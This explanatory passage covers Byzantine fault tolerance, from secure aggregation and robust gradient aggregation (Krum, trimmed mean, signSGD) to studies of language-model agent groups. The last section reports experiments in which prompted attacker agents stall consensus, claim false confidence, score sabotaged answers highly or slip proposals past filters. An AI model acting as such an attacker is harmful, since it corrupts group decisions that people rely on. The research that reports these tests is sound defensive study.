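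The phones need private masks because a phone may be slow instead of disconnected. Suppose the server gives up on C and recovers its pairwise masks, and then C's number arrives. Without a private mask, that number would be 39, and the server could add back the 30 and 40 to get 109, which reveals C's update of 9. With the private mask, C's update stays hidden, but it does not count towards the total. Honest phones never provide shares of both secrets for the same phone.

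A dishonest server might try to get both secrets by equivocating, telling some phones that C had dropped out and others that it had not. In the 2017 protocol, the phones therefore sign the list of survivors and check each other's signatures before they provide any shares. The earlier *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) instead raises the number of shares needed to recover a secret. More than half of the shares are enough if the server is honest about dropouts, but two-thirds are needed if it may lie about them.

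Privacy makes it hard to delete an update later. If the server learned after the calculation that C had cheated, it would need C's pairwise masks to remove C's update from the sum. It already has C's private mask, so it could then read C's update. Gillespie's nodes can delete an update at any time because they keep every update in readable form.

Dropouts also create extra work for the remaining users. In *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* (2026), the server waits for one message from each remaining user, plus one more from each for every dropout.

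### When an earlier vote still deserves to count

For an ensemble, whether to keep a removed model's vote depends mainly on how likely it is to be right. Suppose the other ten models are honest, independent and equally accurate. The removed model's vote can change a simple majority only if the ten are split five to five. The server would then have to toss a coin without that vote, so keeping it improves accuracy if it is right more than half the time.

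Suppose honest models have an accuracy of 0.7 and attackers always vote wrongly. If a fraction *a* of the removed models are attackers, a removed model's vote is right with probability 0.7(1 − *a*). This is below one half when *a* is more than 2/7, or about 29%, so a server should keep the votes of removed models unless attackers make up more than this share of them.

A lost connection is rarely a good enough reason to delete a model's first votes. If one model in eleven is an attacker, and attackers lose their connections as often as honest models, only about 9% of disconnected models are attackers. The case for deletion is stronger if attackers tend to disconnect on purpose after voting.

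A group can learn more from repeated silence, but only under assumptions about the network. *Accountable Liveness* (Lewis-Pye, Roughgarden and co-authors, 2025) studies groups in which between a third and a half of the nodes may be adversarial. A node that sees no progress in a period blames the nodes it holds responsible. The protocol ensures that honest nodes do not blame each other while messages arrive on time, so a majority can blame an honest node only when the network is unreliable. If the network is reliable in more than half of all periods, any node that a majority blames in more than half of all periods must be faulty.

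This simple rule can miss culprits, so the full method first selects the periods that provide the best evidence. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden prove that nodes can be reliably blamed for stalling only if the network is unreliable less than half the time and fewer than half of the nodes are adversarial, whereas proofs of equivocation need neither condition. They mention Ethereum's "inactivity leak" as a practical method for handling stalling. It gradually takes voting weight away from nodes that stay silent while the network cannot finalise its decisions, which reduces the influence of their future votes but leaves their past votes in place.

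If a proof of fraud shows that a model in an ensemble signed both "yes" and "no" for the same photograph, the server has no single vote to keep for that photograph. Counting both would have no effect, because they cancel out. On earlier photographs, the model may have sent everyone the same answer, so the server has to judge how far the later fraud discredits those votes. It should delete the earlier votes if at least 29% of models caught in this way are attackers that always vote wrongly.

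As Gillespie points out, the proof identifies a cryptographic key but not who was responsible, and an attacker who steals an honest node's key can use it to get that node removed permanently. An honest model might also sign two different answers if an operator restored it from a backup and it classified the same photograph again. In both cases, the group has to exclude the key from future votes because it can no longer rely on the key's signatures. But if the group can establish when the key was stolen or the model restored, it has no reason to distrust earlier votes.

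## How are silent and lying workers handled when a model is trained?

So far, the eleven models have voted on photographs after being trained. Machines can also train one shared model together, in which case a faulty machine can spoil the model. A server sends the model's current parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to a group of nodes called workers. Each worker tries the model on a sample of data and returns a gradient, a list with one number for each parameter. The number is positive if raising the parameter would increase the model's error and negative if raising it would reduce the error. The further the number is from zero, the stronger the effect. The server combines the gradients, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and starts the next round.

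The simplest way to combine gradients is to average them. Suppose three workers report 2, 3 and 4 for one parameter. The average and the median are both 3. If the third worker reports 1,000 instead of 4, the average rises to 335, but the median is still 3. Whatever the third worker reports, the median stays between 2 and 3.

A worker that knows the other reports can set the average to any value. If two workers' reports sum to 5, for example, a third can make the average −10 by sending −35. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that the same is true of every weighted sum that gives each worker a nonzero weight, so no such rule can withstand even one Byzantine worker.

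A vote limits the damage. If workers could report only "positive" or "negative", the third worker would have one vote against two, however large a number it would otherwise have sent.

### Voting on the direction

In *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant*, Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues (2018) trained models by majority vote. Each worker sends only the sign of each number in its gradient. The server takes the majority sign for each parameter, and every parameter moves by the same fixed amount in the winning direction. A sign takes one bit where a full number takes 32, so the method also cuts communication 32-fold.

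Bernstein and colleagues proved that training still converges if fewer than half of the workers are adversarial. Their adversaries are weaker than Byzantine ones. They can rescale, randomise or reverse their own gradients, but they have to choose the distortion before they see the gradient. If a share α of the workers are adversarial, the part of the error bound that comes from noise grows by a factor of

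$$\frac{1}{1-2\alpha}$$

The denominator is the number of honest workers minus the number of adversarial workers, divided by the total number of workers. The factor is 1.4 when one of seven workers is adversarial and 7 when three are.

In Bernstein and colleagues' main robustness test, seven machines trained an image classifier while up to three of them reversed every sign. The classifier still learned with three adversaries, though training was slightly unstable until the experimenters reduced the step size.

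Signs discard the size of each number, so the majority can choose the wrong direction even when every worker is honest. In an example from the same paper, a worker's number is 50 a tenth of the time and −1 otherwise. The average is 4.1, but the sign is negative 90% of the time, so the parameter tends to move the wrong way. The convergence proof for small samples rules this out by assuming that the noise is symmetric with a single peak. This was roughly true in the network measured in the paper, but the assumption may fail when workers have different data. If only one of eleven workers has photographs of hairline cracks, its large number counts as a single vote and can be outvoted by the small numbers from the other ten.

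### Krum and the trimmed mean

Krum, a method from Blanchard and colleagues, keeps the full numbers and selects a single worker's gradient. A simpler rule would select the report with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but that rule withstands one liar and not two. Suppose five honest workers report 1, 3, 4, 5 and 8 for a parameter, and two colluding workers report 170 and 999. The 999 raises the average of all seven reports to 170. The average is always the point with the smallest total squared distance to the reports, so the server selects 170.

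Krum prevents this by ignoring distant reports. With n workers, up to f of them Byzantine, the server does the following:

1. For each report, it finds the n − f − 2 closest other reports, which is three in this example.
2. It adds up the squared distances to those reports to get a score.
3. It uses the report with the lowest score and discards the rest.

| Report | Three closest reports | Score |
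|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 4, 5 | 29 |
| 3 | 4, 1, 5 | 9 |
| 4 | 3, 5, 1 | 11 |
| 5 | 4, 3, 8 | 14 |
| 8 | 5, 4, 3 | 50 |
| 170 | 8, 5, 4 | 81,025 |
| 999 | 170, 8, 5 | 2,657,358 |

The server uses 3, which is close to the honest average of 4.2. Real gradients are lists of numbers, so the server measures distances between whole lists instead of between single numbers.

Krum can still choose a lying worker's report if it is close to the honest ones, but such a report can do only limited harm. Blanchard and colleagues used this to prove that Krum works if n is greater than 2f + 2, honest workers draw their data from the same source, and the true gradient is large compared with the noise in an honest report. For seven workers, two of them Byzantine, the gradient has to be more than seven times as large as the noise. Gradients shrink as training approaches a good solution, and false reports can then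 be hard to tell from noisy honest ones. The proof therefore guarantees only that the model reaches a region where the error is nearly flat.

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) instead treats each parameter separately. Its trimmed mean sorts the reports for a parameter, removes the same number from the top and the bottom, and averages the rest. With two removed at each end, the seven reports leave 4, 5 and 8, which average 5.67. If the server removes at least as many reports from each end as there are liars, a false report survives only if it falls between two honest ones. The paper also analyses the plain median, which is 5 here.

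Robustness is not enough by itself, as Yin and colleagues point out, because a server that always outputs zero is immune to liars and learns nothing. They therefore asked how small the error can be. If each of m workers has n data points and a share α of the workers are Byzantine, the error of the trimmed mean is of the order of

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}$$

for a well-behaved class of problems, and no method can do better apart from constants and logarithmic factors. With 100 workers, 10,000 data points each and ten liars, both terms are 0.001. Expanding to 10,000 workers, a tenth of them still liars, would reduce the second term to 0.0001 but leave the first unchanged. More workers therefore cannot compensate for a fixed share of liars, though more data per worker can.

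### What the MultiKrum proof establishes

Krum wastes most of the honest work because it uses only one gradient. MultiKrum instead averages the m gradients with the lowest scores, selected in a single pass. In the example with seven workers, averaging the five lowest-scoring gradients gives exactly the honest average. Blanchard and colleagues had proposed a slower version that runs Krum repeatedly, removing the selected gradient each time. They left the robustness of the single-pass version as an open question, but practitioners adopted it anyway.

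Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, prove that it is robust and measure how robust. They take any set S of n − f reports that might be the honest ones and compare the rule's output F with the average of that set. Their coefficient is the worst possible value of

$$\frac{\lVert F-\bar{x}_S\rVert^{2}}{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert x_i-\bar{x}_S\rVert^{2}}$$

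The ratio divides the squared error of the output by the variance among the honest reports. In the example, Krum's error is 1.2 and the honest variance is 5.36, so the ratio is 1.2² / 5.36, or about 0.27. The coefficient is the highest ratio that any set of reports could produce. The error that remains at the end of training grows at most in proportion to this coefficient.

For 100 workers, ten of them Byzantine, their formulas give these limits:

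| Rule | Coefficient is at least | Coefficient is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule | 0.125 | No limit |
| Krum | 1.20 | 6.56 |
| MultiKrum, averaging 90 reports | 0.50 | 2.62 |

The earlier limit for Krum, from *Fixing by Mixing* (2023), was 6.75. MultiKrum has the better guarantee, but the ranges overlap, so these limits alone do not prove that its true coefficient is lower. In the paper's full title, "optimal" refers to the coefficient, the smallest constant for which the guarantee holds, rather than to MultiKrum. The exact coefficients of the median and the trimmed mean are still unknown. Bareilles and colleagues call theirs the first proof that MultiKrum is robust, although *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) had already proved a related property for a slightly modified version.

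No aggregation rule has a finite coefficient unless more than half of the workers are honest. The server also has to choose f, the number of faulty workers to tolerate, in advance. Bernstein and colleagues trained a classifier with seven workers and set MultiKrum to tolerate two adversaries. With more than two, MultiKrum failed catastrophically, while the accuracy of majority voting declined gradually.

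### A missing gradient

Research on robust training often treats silent and lying workers as one category. Yin and colleagues model crashes and stalled computation as Byzantine faults. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), the published version of the Krum paper, includes slow networks and biased local data among the causes of failure. The guarantees then cover silent workers, but the server may treat them worse than it needs to.

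On a synchronous network, the server has to put something in place of a gradient that never arrives. Blanchard and colleagues' server uses a list of zeros, much as the lieutenants in Lamport's Byzantine generals problem treat a missing order as "retreat". When the server averages the gradients, the zeros only shorten the step. If two workers report 2 and 4 and a third is silent, the average is 2 instead of 3.

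In Krum, a list of zeros can stop the training. In a model with many parameters, the noise in one honest gradient is nearly perpendicular to the noise in another, so the squared distance between the two gradients is about twice the squared size of the noise. The squared distance from the zeros to an honest gradient is the squared size of the noise plus that of the true gradient. Once the true gradient is smaller than the noise, the zeros are closer to the honest gradients than those gradients are to each other. Krum then selects the zeros, and the model doesn't change. The proof for Krum does not cover gradients this small, but training can reach them as the model improves.

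The server can leave a silent worker out. If the network is truly synchronous, a worker that misses the deadline is faulty, so both n and f fall by one, and Krum's requirement that n exceed 2f + 2 still holds. With seven workers and two possible faults, one silence leaves six workers and one possible fault. The server can't make the same adjustment when a worker sends a false gradient, because it doesn't know that the worker is faulty.

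Slow workers, or stragglers, are harder to deal with than dead ones. If ten workers finish in a second and the eleventh takes a minute, a server that waits for everyone needs a minute per round. If it proceeds without the eleventh, it loses an honest worker's gradient.

### Learning without the slowest workers

*Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) studies training on an asynchronous network with no trusted server. Each node has its own data and its own copy of the model. In every round, each node sends its current list of numbers to the others, continues once it has q replies, and ignores any that arrive later. As in other asynchronous protocols, q can be at most the number of honest nodes.

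The impossibility theorem of Fischer and colleagues does not rule this out, because the nodes do not have to agree exactly. They only need to end up with lists that are close to each other and fairly close to the average of the honest nodes' original lists. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that a method for reaching this approximate agreement can be turned into a method for training a model together, and vice versa.

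They give two such methods. In minimum-diameter averaging, a node searches its q replies for the q − f that lie closest together and averages them. The other method combines a trimmed mean with reliable broadcast, a protocol that stops a Byzantine node from sending different lists to different nodes. The table shows how many nodes each method requires and how many Byzantine nodes a group of eleven can therefore tolerate.

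| Method | Synchronous network | Asynchronous network |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum-diameter averaging | n ≥ 4f + 1, so 2 of 11 | n ≥ 6f + 1, so 1 of 11 |
| Reliable broadcast and trimmed mean | n ≥ 2f + 1, so 5 of 11 | n ≥ 3f + 1, so 3 of 11 |

The trimmed mean tolerates more lying nodes than minimum-diameter averaging does, and no method can tolerate more on an asynchronous network. Minimum-diameter averaging needs fewer messages and is more accurate when nearly all nodes are honest. In tests with ten nodes and large image classifiers, it ran at most 1.7 times slower than plain averaging when the nodes had similar data, and almost three times slower than that when they did not.

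Some error is unavoidable on an asynchronous network. With h honest nodes, no protocol can guarantee that the result will be closer to the honest average than

$$\frac{h+2f-q}{h}$$

times the largest distance between two honest nodes' original lists. The numerator has a simple interpretation. Up to f of the q replies that a node counts may be false, which leaves q − f honest ones, so the node may miss h − q + f honest replies. Adding the f false replies gives h + 2f − q. A missing honest reply therefore adds as much to this limit as a false one does. With eight honest nodes, three Byzantine ones and q = 8, a node may count three lies and miss three honest replies, and the limit is 0.75. On a synchronous network it would be f/h, or 0.375.

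The harm from leaving out slow nodes depends on how much the nodes' data differ. If all eleven have similar photographs, their gradients differ mainly by chance, and the nodes can make up for three missing replies by using more photographs each. But if the three slowest nodes are on remote mountain bridges and have the only photographs of frost damage, a group that never waits for them may never learn to recognise it. Robust averaging makes this worse, because gradients from unusual data look like outliers. El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that filtering outliers may discard minorities whose views differ greatly from the rest.

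### Giving several workers the same task

A server that owns all the data can check its workers by giving the same task to several of them. Two honest workers that calculate a gradient from the same data and parameters should get the same result, so any difference exposes a fault. *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* (Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy, 2022) presents two schemes based on such comparisons, Aspis and Aspis+.

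In one example of Aspis, three of seven workers compute each result. There are 35 ways to choose three workers out of seven, so the server splits each batch of data into 35 parts and gives each part to a different trio. Every worker processes 15 parts and shares five of them with each of the other six workers. Together, the workers do three times as much work as they would if each part were processed only once.

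The server then counts how many other workers each worker disagrees with. If at most three workers are Byzantine, an honest worker can disagree only with those, so any worker that disagrees with four or more must be Byzantine. A Byzantine worker that lies about everything disagrees with all four honest workers, so the server catches it.

Colluding workers can avoid this by lying selectively. Suppose three of the seven workers collude and disagree with only three of the four honest ones. Two colluders share a trio with one of those three on nine parts, and the colluders make up the whole trio on one more. If the server uses the majority result for each part, the colluders can corrupt 10 of the 35 parts, or 29%, without reaching the limit of four disagreements. Without copies, three of seven workers would corrupt 43% of the gradients.

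Konstantinidis and colleagues report that their schemes reduced the share of corrupted gradients under strong attacks by between 16% and 99% compared with earlier methods, depending on the setting. If the attackers act at random and do not collude, Aspis detects all of them. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten categories, their schemes had an average accuracy advantage of 25% under the most sophisticated attacks.

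Aspis needs large batches because it divides them into many parts. Aspis+ needs only seven parts for seven workers, and each pair of workers has exactly one part in common. The server shuffles the assignments every round, so a liar is soon checked against many different workers. Against weaker attackers, which changed only every few rounds and had limited ability to collude, Aspis+ found every attacker within about five rounds.

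The server waits for every worker before it compares results, so it would need a timeout to cope with a silent one. Silence also makes wrong answers harder to identify. If one of the seven workers in Aspis drops out, 15 of the 35 parts have only two copies left, and if those two differ, the server cannot tell which is wrong.

### When nobody can repeat the work

Repeating a task on several workers requires sharing the data, which federated learning is designed to avoid. Konstantinidis and colleagues state that their method does not apply to federated learning. The server can compare a phone's gradient only with gradients from other people's data, and an unusual gradient may come from a liar or from an honest owner with unusual photographs. With secure aggregation, the server sees only the sum of the gradients, so it cannot make even this comparison.

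The server may also be faulty. Del Pozzo, Desreumaux and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks*, replace it with several aggregators, fewer than a third of which may be Byzantine. The clients, which are the devices that hold the data, may crash but never lie. In each round, a public rule randomly divides the clients among the aggregators, so no client depends for long on a faulty one. Each aggregator adds up the updates from some of its clients and combines the total with those of other aggregators. If up to f aggregators may be faulty, each one waits for all but f of them, so aggregators can end up with slightly different models.

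An aggregator that simply used the first updates to arrive would favour fast clients. Del Pozzo and colleagues have it wait for more updates than it needs, then choose the clients it has used least often in the past. They tested this with 1,500 simulated clients and one honest aggregator, which used 128 updates per round, on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-5m, a much larger set of images like those in CIFAR-10. They varied which clients were slow:

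| Data held by the slow half of the clients | Fastest replies first | Least-used clients first |
|---|---|---|
| All examples of half the categories | About 50% accuracy on MNIST, 45% on CIFAR-5m | 98% on MNIST, about 72% on CIFAR-5m |
| 90% of all examples | 158 rounds to reach 95% on MNIST | 24 rounds |
| 10% of all examples | Slightly faster learning | Slightly slower learning |

In the first case, fast clients had only the digits 0 to 4 and slow ones only 5 to 9. When training favoured fast clients, the model learned only half the digits, although every update it used was honest. In the last case, the slow clients had little to add, so waiting for them brought no benefit.

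The slow clients in these tests did eventually reply. If a client never replies, no rule for choosing among replies can recover its data. Del Pozzo and colleagues assume in their formal problem that this loss would not matter. If up to 374 of 1,500 clients may crash, they require the data of any 752 clients to lead to the same best model as the data of all 1,500. The division by digits does not meet this condition, since a group of 752 could contain 750 clients with low digits and only two with high ones.

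They also tested faulty aggregators, using the same division of digits between fast and slow clients. In one experiment on MNIST, one, two or three aggregators stopped sending messages after the tenth round. The final accuracy of the other aggregators did not drop. The clients of a crashed aggregator lost their influence for a round, but the next shuffle assigned most of them to a working aggregator.

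In another experiment, a Byzantine aggregator kept running but used only the fastest clients, so its totals covered half of the categories. The accuracy of all the aggregators then fluctuated much more from round to round. Their best accuracy did not clearly fall, probably because the honest aggregators' totals diluted the biased ones.

Each total the biased aggregator sent was a correct sum of honest updates. The other aggregators could still detect the bias by comparing its choice of clients with the rule it should have followed. In Del Pozzo and colleagues' protocol, honest aggregators refuse to help a biased aggregator remove the masks that hide its clients' updates, so it cannot produce a usable total. With this safeguard, training was smoother on both datasets.

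## Do groups of language models fail by wrong answers or by failing to decide?

Groups of language models fail in both ways, and the more common failure depends largely on how the discussion ends. If a group can stop only when enough members vote to stop, most failures are stalls. If software collects an answer at a deadline, a disagreement that would have stalled the group can produce a wrong or divided answer. These groups are also less predictable than the protocols above, because an honest node in Slush follows a fixed rule for changing its answer, while a language model in a group (an agent) may react differently each time to the same messages.

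### Agreeing on a number

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had agents try to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50. Each honest agent started with a random number. In every round, each agent sent all the others a proposal with a short justification, then voted to stop or continue. A run ended when at least two-thirds of all the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. Agreement was valid if all the honest agents then held the same number and at least one of them had started with it.

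Ordinary software can do this task easily when there are no Byzantine agents. If every node adopts the lowest number in the group, all agree after one exchange. Yet only 41.6% of 600 runs without Byzantine agents ended in valid agreement. Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two small models tested, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of runs and groups of sixteen in 33.3%. Qwen3-14B reached valid agreement in 75.4% of runs when its prompt did not mention Byzantine agents, but in only 59.1% when the prompt warned that there might be some.

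Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones based on Qwen3-14B, and ran each combination 25 times. A single Byzantine agent made valid agreement much rarer. Invalid agreement stayed rare, and most failures were timeouts. With up to three Byzantine agents, the groups were within the classical limit of n > 3f, so a suitable algorithm could have reached agreement.

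The Byzantine agents stalled the group by replying. They could not send different messages to different agents or suppress anyone else's messages. They could abstain, but abstaining from the vote on stopping had the same effect as voting to continue, because the two-thirds rule counted all the agents. With one Byzantine agent, six votes were enough to stop, so the group could stop even if two honest agents voted to continue. With three or four, the rule required eight votes, so one honest agent could keep the group going until round 50 by not voting to stop, unless a Byzantine agent voted to stop.

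The prompts also made stalls more likely. Berdoz and colleagues told the Byzantine agents to prevent agreement and advised them that voting to continue was usually best. An attacker that voted to stop while the honest agents were still divided might have caused more invalid outcomes. The honest agents had contradictory instructions, since one rule required all agents to propose the same number and another required this only of the honest ones. An honest agent that followed the first rule would not vote to stop as long as one Byzantine agent proposed a different number. The experiment therefore can't separate the models' weaknesses from the effects of their instructions.

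It also can't show how easily an attacker could lead a group to a wrong answer, because there was no right number to agree on. If a Byzantine agent persuaded everyone to adopt a number that one honest agent had started with, the result still counted as valid. A group inspecting a bridge could make a serious mistake if one member persuaded the rest in the same way.

### Hiding the extreme proposals

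Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tried a similar game with an even smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, and added a classical defence. Their game ended after a fixed number of rounds rather than by a vote, and it failed if the honest agents then held different numbers. A disagreement that would have caused a timeout in the first game therefore left this group split, much as Slush can leave a group split if it stops too early.

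The defence uses the first step of a trimmed mean. If B agents are Byzantine, software removes the B highest and B lowest proposals before an honest agent receives the rest. The agent then chooses its next number itself, whereas the classical algorithms calculate it by a fixed rule. In the main tests, the software knew B exactly. The table shows how often 15 honest agents agreed at different settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Each figure comes from only ten runs.

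| Temperature | Two Byzantine agents, unfiltered | Two, filtered | Four Byzantine agents, unfiltered | Four, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

More time did not replace the filter. With six Byzantine agents, the unfiltered group never agreed, whether it had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

The filter suited this attack unusually well because it removes very high and very low numbers, and Anand and Pappas had told each Byzantine agent to pull the group towards those extremes. They acknowledge that an attacker could evade the filter by proposing numbers within the honest agents' range.

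The filter helped even when every agent was honest: removing six proposals from each end raised agreement from 60% to 100%. With 15 agents, this leaves only the middle three proposals, so the software does most of the narrowing before the models choose. On a second network, where agents could communicate only with some of the others, each agent's software trimmed the proposals it received. The filter added little there because agreement was already common with up to four Byzantine agents, the most that the layout could withstand in theory.

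Newer small models can agree much more reliably on some tasks. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026), agents had to divide goals among themselves without negotiating, which led to 8,511 conflicts. Five of the seven models resolved more than 90% of their conflicts in the first round, and Gemma 4 12B resolved 99.0%. But 82% of the conflicts involved only two agents, and no agent was trying to prevent agreement. The results don't show how these models would perform against an attacker in a group of eleven.

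### Judging every answer at once

A group can also avoid stalls by not depending on any one member. Many designs rely on a series of leaders, like the coordinators in Chandra and Toueg's protocol, so several malicious leaders in a row can cause a long delay. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, proposed a design without leaders called DecentLLMs:

1. Several worker agents answer the question at the same time.
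2. Separate evaluator agents score every answer on five criteria, such as logical consistency, and send their scores to each other.
3. For each answer, the software finds the geometric median of the evaluators' lists of scores. This is the point with the smallest total distance to all the lists, and a few extreme scores move it less than they would move an average.
4. The answer with the highest combined score wins.

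The evaluators needed about 221 seconds to reach a decision, however many Byzantine agents there were. In simulations of two leader-based designs, the time rose almost in proportion to the number of Byzantine agents. These simulations assumed the worst case, in which the malicious leaders all came one after another.

DecentLLMs chose the right answer to 71 of 100 exam questions, compared with 64 for a leader who needed two-thirds of the votes and 50 for one who needed a majority. The comparison again favoured DecentLLMs, because Jo and Park assumed that the leader always proposed roughly the weakest answer that could still win enough votes. A real leader would often have had a better one.

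DecentLLMs is still vulnerable to dishonest scores. In one test, Jo and Park combined eight honest evaluators with up to seven Byzantine ones, and the Byzantine evaluators gave full marks to a sabotaged answer and zero to the rest. The system chose a correct answer when there were six Byzantine evaluators but the sabotaged one when there were seven, although honest evaluators were still the majority. Honest evaluators also made mistakes. In the same example, before the extra attackers joined, one wrong answer had a combined score of 83.0 and one right answer only 55.6.

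### Questions with a right answer

When a task has a right answer, researchers can count wrong answers and missing ones separately. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs of systems in which agents work together on long tasks. Of these, 72 ended with a wrong output and 23 with none, because the agents stalled, ran out of budget or had their output cut off. The split depends partly on the software around the agents, which can turn a stall into a wrong answer by supplying a fallback. In Magentic-One, 55% of the failed runs ended with a fallback answer.

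A higher voting threshold can turn a wrong answer into no decision. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) distinguishes between correct consensus, incorrect consensus and no consensus. If eleven independent models, each with an accuracy of 0.7, need eight matching votes instead of six, the group is wrong 0.4% of the time instead of 7.8%, but undecided 42.6% of the time.

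Groups that discuss a question can also agree too soon. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer and 500 that ended in a right one. Agents agreed prematurely in 71% of the failed debates and 20% of the successful ones. Individual reasoning errors were equally common in both, at 35%, so the successful groups differed mainly in correcting them. Increasing the group from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, and larger groups more often suppressed a correct minority answer.

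Attackers can exploit this willingness to agree. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested groups of seven agents on mathematics competition problems. Four agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a far stronger model than those in the number games, and solved every problem on their own. The other three were attackers that gave wrong answers and claimed complete confidence in them. When the group used an earlier method, in which agents favour whichever peers report the most confidence, the majority of the honest agents was right on only 10% of the problems after six rounds.

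Lee and colleagues had each agent score its peers' answers, discard up to three that scored worse than its own, and then revise its answer. This raised the honest majority's accuracy to 93.3%. But a plain vote on the first answers would have been right every time, by four votes to three, so discussion made this group less accurate even with the better method. The group could not stall, because the experiment ended after six rounds and took each agent's last answer.

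Lee and colleagues point out that agents, like the voting models above, cannot distinguish an attacker from a peer that is honestly wrong.

### Missing and corrupted messages

Missing messages are easier to notice than corrupted ones, as Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, found by interfering with messages between agents. They used 100 tasks with checkable results, such as repairing software and using websites, and ran them more than 29,000 times. They counted how many of the failed runs had continued without any immediate sign of trouble:

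| What happened to the message | Failures with no immediate sign |
|---|---|
| Evidence never reached the next agent, or missed its deadline | 0% |
| A request for work never arrived | 2.3% |
| The content was corrupted | 26.3% |
| Part of the content was missing | 76.2% |

Messages with part of their content missing were the hardest to notice because they still looked normal. In one run, the agent responsible for checking a message accepted it even though it lacked three required pieces of evidence.

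In the experiment's simplest layout, one agent's evidence passed through a checker to the agent that made the final decision. Another layout added a direct line to that last agent. The extra line raised the success rate by about 67 percentage points when the evidence went missing on its way to the checker, but by only about 42 points when the evidence was corrupted, probably because the last agent then had to choose between two conflicting versions.

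Which fault did more harm depended on the task. With the extra line, corrupted evidence caused 3.1% of software repairs to fail, and incomplete evidence caused all of them to fail. In online shopping, 99.6% of tasks failed with corrupted evidence and 53.0% failed with incomplete evidence.

A group of models loses little accuracy if it does not wait for late replies. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, found that the slowest of three models took between 11 and 64 times as long per round as the fastest. The slowest model was not always the same one, so a group could not exclude it in advance. Their protocol, Aegean, accepts an answer once two of three agents have given it in two consecutive rounds. Compared with waiting for everyone, this made the group between 1.2 and 20 times faster and lowered its accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points.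 Accepting an answer after a single round of agreement reduced accuracy on simple arithmetic problems from about 98% to 85%.

The proof that Aegean's later answers are never worse than its earlier ones assumes that an agent that reads several answers always does at least as well as the best of them. Ruan and colleagues' own test contradicts this assumption. On competition mathematics, a weak model improved from 3% to 54.4% after reading a stronger model's answers, but this was still below the stronger model's 70%. The protocol also covers only agents that stop or lag, not agents that lie.

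Missing votes do more damage when the group keeps a fixed threshold. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 language models judged whether the outputs of six other models were valid, and the group accepted an output if at least eight voted "valid". When 9.7% of the votes were missing, the group's largest error for any of the six models was 14.8%. Repairing the data reduced the missing votes to 3.5% and the largest error to 4.8%.

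Missing votes hardly affected a rule that counts objections. If all 14 judges vote, requiring ten "valid" votes has the same result as rejecting any output with five or more "invalid" votes. But if nine vote "valid" and five don't reply, the first rule rejects the output and the second accepts it.
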